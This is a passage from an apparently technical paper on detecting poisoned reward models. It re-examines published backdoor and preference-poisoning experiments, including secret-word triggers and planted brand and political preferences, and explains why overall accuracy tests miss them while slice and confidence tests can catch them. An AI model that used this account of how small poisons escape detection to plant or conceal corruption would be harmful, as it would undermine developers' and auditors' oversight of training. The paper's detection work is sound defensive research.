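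Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found much larger variation in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They compared several datasets and training schedules and spent weeks explaining the differences before retraining one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 items, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between the best and worst runs was 7.7 points, more than twice the sampling error of about 3.4 points either way on a benchmark of that size. Retraining overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

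Kirouane and Petrocheilos show that training runs can vary widely, but their σ of 4.4 points is probably too pessimistic for reward models. In their low-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. A reward model can't fail in that way because it outputs a number. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also note that their models route each word through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and that this may increase the variation.

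The table applies the formula to these measurements. Where the source gives a range, the last column does too.

| Source | What was trained | Runs behind each estimate | σ in points | Runs per arm for a 0.4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Image classifiers, long training | 60,000 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Reward models, preference tasks | 25 | 0.3–0.8 | 9–63 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Code models, 32 billion parameters | 3 | up to about 0.5 | up to about 25 |
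| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Code models, 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.7–1.0 | 49–99 |
| *SD-Search* | Question-answering models | 5 | 0.7–0.8 | 49–63 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek reasoning model | 3 | 4.4 | 1,900 |

Estimates of variation from three runs are very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for their σ that runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs can also make results look more consistent than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, compared results from 3 seeds with results from 20. On two of its tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 varied more.

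Even 25 runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If they were all independent and gave σ = 0.6, the 95% interval for σ would be about 0.47 to 0.83, and the running example could need anywhere from about 22 to 68 runs per arm. The true uncertainty is greater because Eisenstein and colleagues trained their models in groups of five that shared a pretraining run. An auditor should therefore treat 36 runs per arm as a planning figure and recalculate it after the first few runs.

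### Similar accuracy, different preferences

Two reward models with equal accuracy may have learned different preferences. A training process is underspecified when its runs perform equally well on data like the training data but differently on other data. Eisenstein and colleagues found this in their reward models. They used one model to choose the best of several responses, then scored the winner with the others. Models built on a different pretraining run gave it significantly lower scores than the model that had chosen it. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, on both preference tasks and at every model size.

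Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model and measured how closely pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking of its responses. Agreement fell during training, especially when the policy was allowed to move further from its starting point. The preference pairs determined how the models ranked responses like those in the data, but much of how they ranked other responses depended on the random seed.

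An auditor who sees accuracy change on a narrow subject should consider that ordinary runs may also differ a lot there if few training pairs cover it, even when their overall accuracy is almost the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a similar effect in a logic test whose answers are "true", "false" or "unknown". Changing only the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two classes barely moved. The poison in the running example causes a smaller change.

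Two training runs can have the same overall score but differ on one slice of the test. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether a model can reconstruct a sequence of up to six events, and reports results for models trained on preference data with two seeds each. With SimPO, a method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs, both runs scored 57.2% overall, but they scored 57.0% and 55.0% on the four-event questions. With KTO, a related method, the overall scores were 47.8% and 50.3%, but the four-event scores were 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers out of 200. Two seeds are too few to establish how large such variation usually is, but these results show that a stable overall score doesn't guarantee that every slice is stable.

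Comparing runs on the same data won't reveal a fault that appears in all of them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to be helpful, about half of the responses were lists under three of five reward models, and under an ensemble of all five. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. The models had all learned to overvalue the same feature from the same pairs. Models would learn a poisoned preference in the same way, so if an auditor retrains a model ten times on the suspect data and all ten agree, that doesn't show the data are clean. For a useful comparison, the auditor also needs runs on data without the poison.

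### When there is no clean twin

An auditor who downloads a finished reward model usually can't train an uncorrupted version for comparison, so the baseline has to be other reward models, which differ in base model, data and training recipe.

The base model alone can move the score by several points. Ahrabian and colleagues used the same preference data for all 40 of their base models and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The best base model in each size group beat the Llama 3 model of similar size by 3% to 14%. Four versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, illustrate the differences on RewardBench:

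| Base model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before any instruction training | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Meta's instruction-trained version | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |

The reward model built on Hermes 3 scores 10.7 points lower in Reasoning than the one built on Meta's version, and about the same or higher in the other sections. An auditor who knew only the scores could easily suspect an attack on code or mathematics. But both models were trained on the same preference data, and the gap came from what their base models had learned beforehand.

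Public leaderboards also mix in differences in data and recipe. In RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.), two Skywork models with the same generation of training recipe score 84.1 and 78.4, the first built on Llama 3.1 8B and the second on Qwen3 8B. Scores vary even among models with the same base. Four reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B score 72.8, 73.1, 73.9 and 84.1.

The score can change more between two releases of nominally the same model than it does under the attack. Skywork's reward model based on Gemma 2 27B scores 75.8, and its version 0.2 scores 75.3. Between the two, Factuality rose by 3.0 points, Math fell by 3.3 and Precise Instruction Following fell by 2.8. Nothing suggests that anyone poisoned version 0.2, but an auditor who used the first release as the baseline would see a larger overall drop than in the running example, and larger changes in single domains.

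More baselines don't solve the problem, because there is still only one suspect. If comparable clean models have a standard deviation of τ and the auditor has m of them, the smallest drop that the auditor can reliably detect in the suspect is

2.80 × τ × √(1 + 1/m).

Adding baselines shrinks the 1/m term, but the 1 remains because it represents random variation in the suspect model's own training. The scores of the four models built on Llama 3.1 8B have a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That estimate is rough, and one high score accounts for most of it. If it is accurate, the auditor could detect only drops of 15 points or more, however many baselines were available.

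Even if the developer published the whole recipe and the auditor could train any number of clean models with it, the smallest detectable drop in a single suspect model would be 1.7 points when τ is 0.6 points. That is nearly three times the largest drop that any attack on the target slice in the running example could cause.

An auditor who has the training data can retrain the suspect recipe too, to get more than one model in each arm, but must still find a clean version of the data. One option is to leave out one source at a time. Banerjee and colleagues' training set, for example, merges eight public preference datasets, so the auditor could train one arm on all eight and eight more arms that each omit one. At 36 runs per arm, that makes 324 runs, or nearly two years on the four processors they used. Leaving out a source also removes its honest pairs, which can change accuracy on unrelated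 items by more than the poison does.

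## What published poisoning experiments could have detected

Papers on poisoning reward models often report that accuracy on ordinary test pairs did not change, and conclude that the attack is hard to notice. But the test set may contain nothing the attack affects, or the experiment may have too few test pairs or training runs to show a small drop. The reported figures are often enough to work out which of these applies and how large a drop each experiment could have detected.

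### A trigger that the ordinary test set lacks

Rando and Tramèr trained reward models from versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scored each model twice on the same test set of about 2,200 pairs, once with the original prompts and once with the secret word added to every prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Share of training data poisoned | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
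|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 75% to 44% at 0.5% poison, matches the average of the two sizes. (The text once prints this share as 0.05%, but 212 poisoned pairs are 0.5% of a training set in which 4,253 pairs make up 10%.)

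With the trigger, the 7B model loses 31 points at the lowest poisoning rate. By the formula for models tested on separate pairs, about 37 pairs per model would be enough to detect that drop. On ordinary prompts, the same formula puts the smallest detectable drop at about 3.7 points with 2,200 pairs. Since all the models ranked the same pairs, comparing them pair by pair could have detected a drop of about 1.9 points, assuming that two models disagree on 10% of pairs. The paper reports only the totals, so a reader can't make that comparison.

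Rando and Tramèr also tried two other ways of choosing which pairs to poison, for a total of 17 poisoned 7B models. All 17 scored higher on ordinary prompts than the clean model, with accuracies between 73.3% and 74.8%. If the poison had no effect on these prompts, each of the 18 models would be equally likely to score lowest, so the clean one would do so about 6% of the time. The 13B results went the other way, with five of the six poisoned models scoring below the clean one and the six averaging 0.7 points less. The most likely explanation is that the clean 7B model scored a little low by chance and the clean 13B model a little high, but we can't check this with only one clean model of each size.

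### What the plus-or-minus sign covers

Baumgärtner and colleagues report a margin for their poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary pairs. On HH-RLHF, the clean model scored 71.8% and the poisoned ones 71.8 ± 0.6%. On Stanford Human Preferences, the clean model scored 72.6% and the poisoned ones 72.7 ± 0.4%.

The ± is the standard deviation across 12 poisoned models, one for each combination of six targets and two tones, according to a recalculation from the paper's results for each target. It therefore combines random variation between training runs with any differences between the attacks. It does not measure the sampling error of the test set, which is larger, at about 0.9 points for one score on the 2,354 HH-RLHF test pairs.

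The average of the 12 poisoned models is fairly precise, but each dataset has only one clean model to compare it with. If clean runs vary as much as the poisoned models did, the smallest average drop the experiment could reliably detect is about 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 1.1 on Stanford Human Preferences. Training another 12 poisoned models would hardly help, because the random variation in the single clean run would remain. Twelve clean models per dataset would have lowered these limits to about 0.7 and 0.4 points, barely enough to detect a drop as large as the one in the running example on Stanford Human Preferences.

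The difference in accuracy between one clean model and one poisoned model is a poor guide to whether the attack worked. On Stanford Human Preferences, the lowest score was 71.6%, from the model poisoned to favour hostile mentions of Planned Parenthood. That is one point below the clean model, a statistically significant difference if all 18,409 preference pairs are treated as independent. They come from only 2,123 prompts, however, so the true sampling error is larger. This attack was one of those that failed, as the language model produced the intended mention in only 1.2% of its top-ranked responses after three rounds of training. On HH-RLHF, the models poisoned to favour praise of Antifa and of Coca Cola tied for the lowest score, 71.0%, and both attacks succeeded almost completely.

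The spread can also be much wider. In one variant on HH-RLHF, Baumgärtner and colleagues left out the pairs that teach the model which tone to prefer. The six models that favoured praise then scored 70.6 ± 3.3% on ordinary pairs. Those figures would fit one model falling to about 64% and the other five staying near 72%, although the paper does not give the individual scores. An auditor might well notice an eight-point drop, but couldn't tell from the score whether poison or an unstable training run caused it.

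Among pairs that contain the target, the share in which the model preferred the planted reply to the originally preferred one rose from 22% to 88% on HH-RLHF and from 65% to 90% on Stanford Human Preferences. About a dozen such pairs per model would be enough to detect the first change, and about 40 would be enough to detect the second.

### "No significant drop" and "no drop"

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally accurate unless there is strong evidence against it, so with few test pairs it can miss a large drop in accuracy. With 20 pairs per model, it would miss a 10-point drop about nine times in ten.

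A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest drop that would be acceptable, and assumes that the suspect model is worse than the baseline by at least that much. The suspect passes only if the data contradict this assumption. At a 5% error rate, it passes when

observed drop + 1.645 × standard error < margin.

The left-hand side is the largest drop that the data do not rule out. A small experiment has a large standard error, which makes this test harder to pass but an ordinary significance test easier to pass. An equivalence test consists of two non-inferiority tests, one in each direction, so it also requires that the suspect not be better than the baseline by more than the margin.

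The table applies the non-inferiority calculation to the two sets of experiments, with gains shown as negative drops. For Rando and Tramèr, the standard error covers only the sampling of test pairs, as if each model had ranked a separate set. For Baumgärtner and colleagues, it covers the variation between runs, with a multiplier of 1.80 instead of 1.645 because the spread is estimated from 12 models.

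| Comparison | Observed drop in points | Smallest drop reliably detected | Largest drop not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B, 10% poison | −1.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Rando and Tramèr, 13B, 10% poison | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF, average attack | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Stanford Human Preferences, average attack | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

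An ordinary test finds no significant drop in any row. But the 13B model fails the non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, because its data are compatible with a loss of 3.5 points. The 7B model passes, but partly because its clean baseline scored low.

If the two models have the same true accuracy but disagree on 10% of items, a non-inferiority test needs about 39,000 shared items to have an 80% chance of showing that any drop in accuracy is smaller than 0.4 points. An equivalence test, which must show that the accuracies differ by less than 0.4 points in either direction, needs about 54,000. With RewardBench's 2,985 items, the smallest practical margin for a non-inferiority test is about 1.4 points.

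A model that passes may still be corrupted, because the margin applies to overall accuracy. In the running example, corrupting the target slice can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so a model could get every slice item wrong and stay within a one-point margin. At 75% accuracy, the same is true of any slice that covers up to 1.3% of the benchmark. The strictest limit in the table, 0.6 points, is about equal to the maximum drop in the running example. To rule out a 50-point swing on 0.8% of items, an auditor has to set the margin below 0.4 points, and no published experiment described here comes close to supporting a margin that small.

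A developer who only wants to know whether a new reward model is about as good overall as the old one can use a wider margin, but the result isn't evidence that nobody tampered with the model.

### Preference training that raised the score

Overall performance can rise after poisoning if the baseline is an earlier stage of the same model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* started with two language models that had already learned to answer in the style of HH-RLHF and trained them on preference pairs, a tenth of which were poisoned. It then scored the models' helpfulness against the responses HH-RLHF's annotators had chosen.

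| Model | Helpfulness score before | Helpfulness score after | Negative stance on AI, before | Negative stance on AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 39.4 | 40.4 | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 58.2 | 76.5 | 1% | 7% |

The last two columns give the share of responses to new prompts about AI that took the attacker's stance. Both models learned the poisoned preference much more thoroughly than these shares suggest. On the poisoned training pairs, Pythia gave the attacker's response the higher probability 98.7% of the time, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so 99.6% of the time, up from 1.3%.

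The baseline is the model before any preference training, so the rise in helpfulness does not measure the effect of the poison. Nine tenths of the new pairs were honest, and they probably account for the gain. An otherwise identical model trained without the poison might have reached 75 or 80 instead of 76.5, and the experiment can't show which. Without that comparison, the smallest detectable drop can't be calculated. There was also only one run per model, which the paper acknowledges.

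The comparison is still realistic, because a developer who tries out a new dataset naturally compares the model before and after training on it. Qwen's gain of 18.3 points is 46 times the drop in the running example, so it would hide the effect of a poison that lowers accuracy only slightly. The poisoned model would also easily pass a non-inferiority test against the earlier model.

The paper's other experiments used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. When the benchmark itself was clean, a higher share of poison in the training data gave a smaller improvement on all three tasks. A before-and-after comparison would miss this effect because it doesn't compare different doses of poison, although these too were single runs.

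### Random label errors in training

Honest annotators also make mistakes, and in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how many wrong training labels a reward model can tolerate. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rate how strongly they prefer one response to the other on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They replaced a share of the ratings with random ones, trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks.

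| Ratings replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Replacing a quarter of the ratings with random ones lowers the RewardBench score by 3.9 points. This corrupts fewer than a quarter of the preferences, because a random rating often favours the right response. Three of the seven levels favour the first response, three favour the second and one is a tie, so a random rating reverses a clear preference three times in seven. Replacing 25% of the ratings therefore reverses about 11% of all ratings and turns up to 4% more into ties.

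Reward models tolerate scattered errors because correct labels outnumber wrong ones on each subject. Suppose a training set has 100 nearly identical pairs, 11 of them with swapped labels. The standard loss is lowest when the model gives the better response an 89% chance of being preferred, which is a score lead of ln(89/11), or about 2.1 points. The errors shrink the lead but do not reverse it. If 60 labels were swapped, the loss-minimizing lead would be ln(40/60), or about −0.4, and the model would prefer the worse response. Afsharrad and colleagues use a different loss that accounts for the strength of preference, but the majority matters there too. Random errors seldom make up a majority on any subject, but targeted corruption can do so with far fewer wrong labels in total, so tolerance of random noise is not evidence of tolerance to an attack.

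The evidence for the 3.9-point drop is mixed. The RewardBench test set was large enough, since a comparison of two separate scores on it can detect a drop of about 2.9 points. But Afsharrad and colleagues report one model for each noise level, and their other results suggest that scores vary widely between runs. In a second experiment, they moved ratings up or down by only one level, which should do less damage. The average RewardBench score was 84.3 with no ratings shifted, 80.8 with 75% shifted and 84.6 with all of them shifted. Accuracy in the Reasoning section was 72.6% with 75% shifted and 88.1% with all of them shifted. The five average scores from this experiment, including the one without noise, have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If that is typical of repeated runs, a comparison of one model with another can reliably detect only drops of about six points or more.

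A single drop of 3.9 points would then be weak evidence, but the scores keep falling as the share of random ratings rises, and chance rarely produces such a steady decline. An experiment with four doses can be convincing even if no two neighbouring doses differ significantly.

On RM-Bench, the same 25% noise raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Afsharrad and colleagues say in their main text that performance at 25% noise matches the clean baseline, which is true for RM-Bench but not for RewardBench. The two results may still be consistent, because the clean model has less accuracy to lose on RM-Bench. It scores 34 points above chance on RewardBench but only 15 points above chance on RM-Bench, where it ranks just 51.5% of the code comparisons correctly. Noise that removed about a ninth of the model's advantage over chance would lower its accuracy by 3.9 points on RewardBench and 1.8 points on RM-Bench.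 A drop of 1.8 points could go undetected, since the smallest drop that RM-Bench can reliably detect is between two and six points, depending on how strongly the nine comparisons for each prompt are correlated.

These results also allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy a reward model would lose if poisoned labels acted as ordinary errors. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, correcting or deleting 2.4% of the pairs raised accuracy by 0.5 points, and here reversing about 11% lowered it by 3.9. Together they suggest a loss of 0.2 to 0.4 points for every 1% of labels that are wrong, although the models and test sets differ. At that rate, the 10% poison that Rando and Tramèr added would reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts by two to four points. Their 7B model gained 1.0 point and their 13B model lost 1.4. The models seem to have linked the swapped labels to the trigger, so the poison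 reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts less than careless annotation would have.

### When a null result is informative

A test that finds no significant difference is informative only if it would probably have found one had the attack worked. For the ordinary test sets in these experiments, that probability depends on how many items contain the target.

In Rando and Tramèr's 7B model with 0.5% poison, the trigger lowers accuracy by 31 points. The test can detect a fall of 3.7 points in overall accuracy, so about 12% of the test prompts, or some 260 pairs, would have to contain the secret word for the attack to cause a detectable fall. Almost certainly none of the ordinary prompts contained it. Overall accuracy would have stayed about the same whether the attack succeeded or failed, so the null result is not evidence either way about the corrupted preference. It does limit how much damage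 the poison could have done elsewhere, which is why Rando and Tramèr reported it.

Few ordinary pairs are likely to involve the natural targets that Baumgärtner and colleagues chose. Even if poisoning lowered accuracy on the targeted pairs by 50 points, about 3.5% of the HH-RLHF test pairs (83 of 2,354) would have to involve those targets to cause a detectable drop of 1.8 points in overall accuracy.

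Unlike targeted corruption, random label noise can affect any item. RM-Bench's flat score at 25% noise is therefore evidence, though imprecise, about the effect of noise.

The same papers contain much more useful null results, from test sets in which every item involves the target. Adding the secret word to every prompt changed the clean models' accuracy by 0.2 and 0.3 points, while the smallest amount of poisoning changed accuracy by more than 30 points. Rando and Tramèr could therefore rule out the word itself as the cause of the larger change.

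They also trained language models against the poisoned reward models and added the trigger to 224 test prompts. The trigger produced harmful responses when at least 5% of the preference data was poisoned, but not at lower rates, even though 0.5% was enough to corrupt the reward model. Because every test prompt contained the trigger, the lack of harmful responses at lower rates is evidence that the corruption often fails to reach the trained language model. These results are for one pass of reinforcement learning over the data, however. With two passes, an attack that poisoned 3% of the data succeeded.

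## What other tests of the same scores can detect

Overall accuracy uses very little of the information in a reward model's scores. An auditor who suspects a particular target can test only the items that touch it. In the running example, 18 such items per model are enough, compared with 185,000 ordinary ones. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular target can test many subjects at once, or measure how far the scores moved instead of how many rankings reversed. These searches need more items than a targeted test, and they find nothing if the benchmark has no items on the target.

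### Testing only the target slice

In the running example, accuracy on the target slice falls from 75% to 25%. The formula for separate item sets then gives

7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1875) / 0.5² ≈ 12 slice items per model.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for a dozen items. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of every possible split of right and wrong rankings between the two models, has only 61% power with 12 items per model and needs 18 per model to reach 80%. If both models rank the same items and the corruption only turns right rankings into wrong ones, the exact version of McNemar's test needs 15 items for 80% power.

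To see how much this saves, write V for the sum of the two models' variances per item, which is about 0.375 both on the slice and on the whole benchmark. Testing overall accuracy takes

7.85 × V / (s² × swing²) items,

while testing the slice takes

7.85 × V / swing² slice items.

An auditor who draws items at random needs 1/s draws on average to find one in the slice. The total is then the second expression divided by s, which is smaller than the first expression by a factor of 1/s. At 0.8% coverage that factor is 125, so the auditor needs about 1,500 random items per model (2,250 with the exact test) instead of 185,000. An auditor who writes items specifically for the slice needs only the number given by the second expression, which is smaller than the first by a factor of 1/s².

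A slice test needs fewer items because it leaves out those that add noise but no signal. If the two models disagree on 10% of all items, a test of overall accuracy needs 49,000 shared items, while a slice test needs about 1,900 random ones to collect the 15 slice items it requires. If the poison is the only difference between the models, the other items add no noise, and the slice test has almost no advantage. The overall test then needs 2,000 items, which contain about 16 slice items.

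Companies that run experiments on their websites have the same problem when a change affects only a few visitors. They use triggered analysis, which counts only the users whom the change could have affected. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) shows that including everyone else dilutes the effect and raises the variance. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and Salama-Manteau, 2021) estimates that triggered analysis reduces the variance by the same factor of 1/s, where s is here the share of users affected, so with a 5% share the variance falls by a factor of about 20.

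Triggered analysis requires knowing which users would have encountered the change, even in the control group, where none could. Deng and colleagues developed a method for experiments that record this only for the group that received the change. An auditor's task is easier because both models can rank every item. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) defines the relevant observations as those where the two versions give different outputs. McNemar's test does the same by counting only discordant items. But many items are discordant because of the random seed, and an auditor who doesn't know the target can't remove that noise.

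A slice test needs more items when its list includes some that the corruption can't change. In an earlier invented example, a keyword search found 20 items on drug companies, but the corruption could change only six of them. If an auditor tests everything that such a search finds, a 50-point swing on three tenths of the items averages out to a 15-point swing on all of them, and the number of items needed per model rises from 12 to about 150.

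A list can also be too narrow. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a preference for one company partly spread to its competitors. If an auditor has equal numbers of items on the target and on a competitor, adding the competitor's items increases the power of the test when the swing on them is more than 41% of the swing on the target. In their experiments on HH-RLHF, the swing on similar names was about 64% of the swing on the targets, assuming clean models treat both alike, so an auditor would do better to include them.

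Existing benchmarks are just about large enough to test a subject with 0.8% coverage. There would be about 15 items on the subject in RewardBench 2, 24 in RewardBench and 128 in the human-preference part of PPE. At 0.1% coverage, the numbers fall to 2, 3 and 16. Retraining with a new seed can also change accuracy on the subject, so a significant difference between two single models doesn't establish that someone poisoned the data.

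### Testing many slices

An auditor with no particular target in mind can divide the benchmark into slices, one for each brand, country or political cause that might plausibly have been targeted, and test them all. Testing many slices produces false alarms. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students, in which a young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone. Likewise, 1,000 slice tests of two equally good models at that level would give about 50 false alarms.

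The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 slices, each test is allowed a rate of 0.005% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The threshold for an alarm rises from 1.96 standard errors to 4.06, and the first factor in the formula rises from 7.85 to about 24, so each slice needs roughly three times as many items.

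| Slices tested (K) | Slice items per model, 75% to 25% | Fewest losses that can be significant, if there are no gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 |
| 100 | 28 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 19 |

The middle column uses the normal formula, and the last column uses the exact test on shared items. Each tenfold increase in the number of slices adds only about eight items to what each slice needs, but filling many slices takes a large benchmark. If 1,000 slices don't overlap, their average coverage can't exceed 0.1%, and giving each one 36 items requires 36,000 items, more than twice the size of PPE. In RewardBench 2, the same slices would average fewer than two items each. At K = 1,000, a slice with fewer than 16 items can't reach significance on shared items, so the auditor should drop such slices before testing. Keeping them only makes the threshold stricter for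 the rest.

Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, which may be stricter than an audit needs if someone can check each flagged slice by hand. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values of all K tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/K, the second smallest with 2 × 5%/K, and so on.
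3. Find the last one that is below its limit, and flag it together with every slice that has a smaller p-value.

Suppose the four smallest p-values among 1,000 slices are 0.00002, 0.00008, 0.00012 and 0.0004. Their limits are 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.00015 and 0.0002, so the procedure flags three slices. Bonferroni would flag only one.

The gain depends on how many slices the corruption affects. If it affects 20 of the 1,000 slices and the procedure finds 16 of them, the limit is about 16 times looser than Bonferroni's, and each slice needs about 27 items instead of 36. If it affects only one slice, the limit is the same as Bonferroni's, so there is almost no gain. An attack on one brand is much closer to the single-slice case, unless the preference spreads widely to similar names.

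If the benchmark has no items in the affected slice, no value of K helps, because dividing the benchmark more finely adds no data to test. To find the corruption, the auditor has to guess which subject it targets and write new items about it.

Guessing a secret trigger is infeasible because it takes too much computation. An auditor could in principle test every string of eight lowercase letters by adding it to ordinary prompts. With a Bonferroni correction for 209 billion tests, detecting a 50-point swing requires only about 100 items per string, but scoring them all would take about 21 trillion rankings per model.

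### What the size of a score gap adds

A ranking shows only whether the better response scored higher. The gap (the better response's score minus the other's) changes even when a corruption is too weak to reverse the ranking. In the earlier example with eight slice items, a bonus of 0.2 points for the worse response left accuracy unchanged but reduced all eight gaps. If each gap were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would move in the same direction only 0.8% of the time.

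The advantage can be worked out if the gaps follow a bell curve. Measure them in standard deviations, and suppose that 75% are positive. Then a small fall d in every gap lowers accuracy by about 0.32 × d, because 0.32 is the height of the curve at zero. The number of items needed is proportional to the variance per item divided by the square of the change. For two separate sets of items, this gives

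- gaps: 1 / d²
- accuracy: 0.1875 / (0.32 × d)² ≈ 1.85 / d²

so accuracy needs nearly twice as many items. The advantage is larger when both models rank the same items. If two clean runs disagree on 10% of rankings, their gaps on the same item typically differ by about 0.39 standard deviations, a variance of 0.155. The gap test then needs 0.155 / d² and accuracy 0.1 / (0.32 × d)² ≈ 0.99 / d², or about six times as many. The more closely the two models agree, the greater the advantage.

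Score gaps are harder to compare between models than accuracy is, because reward scores have no fixed scale. A second training run may produce gaps that are 20% wider on every item without changing any preference. An auditor who compares two models by their gaps therefore has to put the gaps on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's gaps by its typical gap on items unrelated to the target. A few extreme gaps can also dominate an average. Gaps are most useful for detecting weak corruptions, because when a corruption is strong enough to reverse half the rankings in a slice, accuracy on a dozen or so items from that slice is enough to detect it.

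### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of scale by comparing a reward model with itself. It measures whether the model's confidence in its preferences falls when someone changes the text in a way that shouldn't matter. For each preference pair, the confidence is σ(gap), the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better response. The method subtracts the confidence after the change from the confidence before it.

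A paired permutation test decides whether the average fall could be due to chance. If the change had no effect, the original and altered versions would be interchangeable, so the sign of each difference would be random. The program therefore flips the signs at random many times and calculates the test statistic, the average difference divided by its standard error, after each round. If c of B rounds give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

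(c + 1) / (B + 1).

Zang and colleagues also calculate an effect size, which is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. A significance test alone would flag trivial changes in a large enough dataset, so they count a model as failing only if the p-value is below the threshold and the effect size exceeds a tolerable margin.

The tests cover ten changes. Five affect the prompt: added quotation marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typos. The other five rewrite the responses with synonyms, at greater length, in Markdown, in another language, or in another language with added structure. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for running ten tests. It estimates the probability that each null hypothesis is true and loosens the p-value threshold for tests where that probability is lower. For example, an estimate of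 0.5 doubles a test's threshold.

The method was applied to 26 existing reward models on RM-Bench. On the chat items, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, while odd spacing did so for only three. According to the text, 80.7% of the models (21 of 26) failed at least one test, but the results table shows 22. Failures were much rarer on mathematics and code. None of the 26 models was deliberately corrupted, so these results show how reward models respond to style and language but provide no direct evidence about poisoning.

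In one experiment that bears on corruption, Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and trained two language models against each, one in ordinary conditions and one with altered text. GPT-4o then judged which of the two gave better answers. The higher the reward model's measured risk, the worse the language model trained on altered text tended to do (rank correlation −0.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor (correlation −0.26). This supports the idea that shifts too small to change accuracy can matter in training. But correlations from ten models are very imprecise, and the 95% interval for the accuracy correlation is roughly −0.8 to 0.4. Choosing models from the two ends of the risk scale also favours risk over accuracy as a predictor.

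To look for corruption, an auditor would have to choose different changes. Adding a random username to a prompt won't reveal a secret trigger, because the username will almost certainly differ from it. Rando and Tramèr's test on prompts with the trigger has the same structure as Reward Auditor, but it relied on knowing the secret word. For a brand, an auditor could add a sentence of praise to the worse response in every pair, once for the suspected brand and once for a comparable one. If the model's confidence falls much further with the suspected brand, the model favours it. Every pair would mention the target, so the effect would not be diluted. The auditor wouldn't need a clean model, but would need a list of brands to try.

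Such an auditor should also test for changes in both directions. Reward Auditor tests only for falls in confidence, because Zang and colleagues argue that a rise is not a risk that needs fixing. In the part of RM-Bench where the model should answer harmless questions, formatting the responses in Markdown raised the confidence of Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B by 1.25 standard deviations, and the method doesn't flag this. A corrupted preference that agreed with the benchmark's labels would also raise confidence.

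### Finding a few shifted items without a list

An auditor can search for corruption without specifying a slice by using one number per item that shows how unusual the suspect model's gap is. With several clean runs, the auditor could compute this number by subtracting the suspect's gap from the average clean gap and dividing by the usual variation between runs. If nothing is wrong, these numbers should follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If someone has corrupted a small share ε of the items, the numbers for those items should follow a curve shifted by some amount μ.

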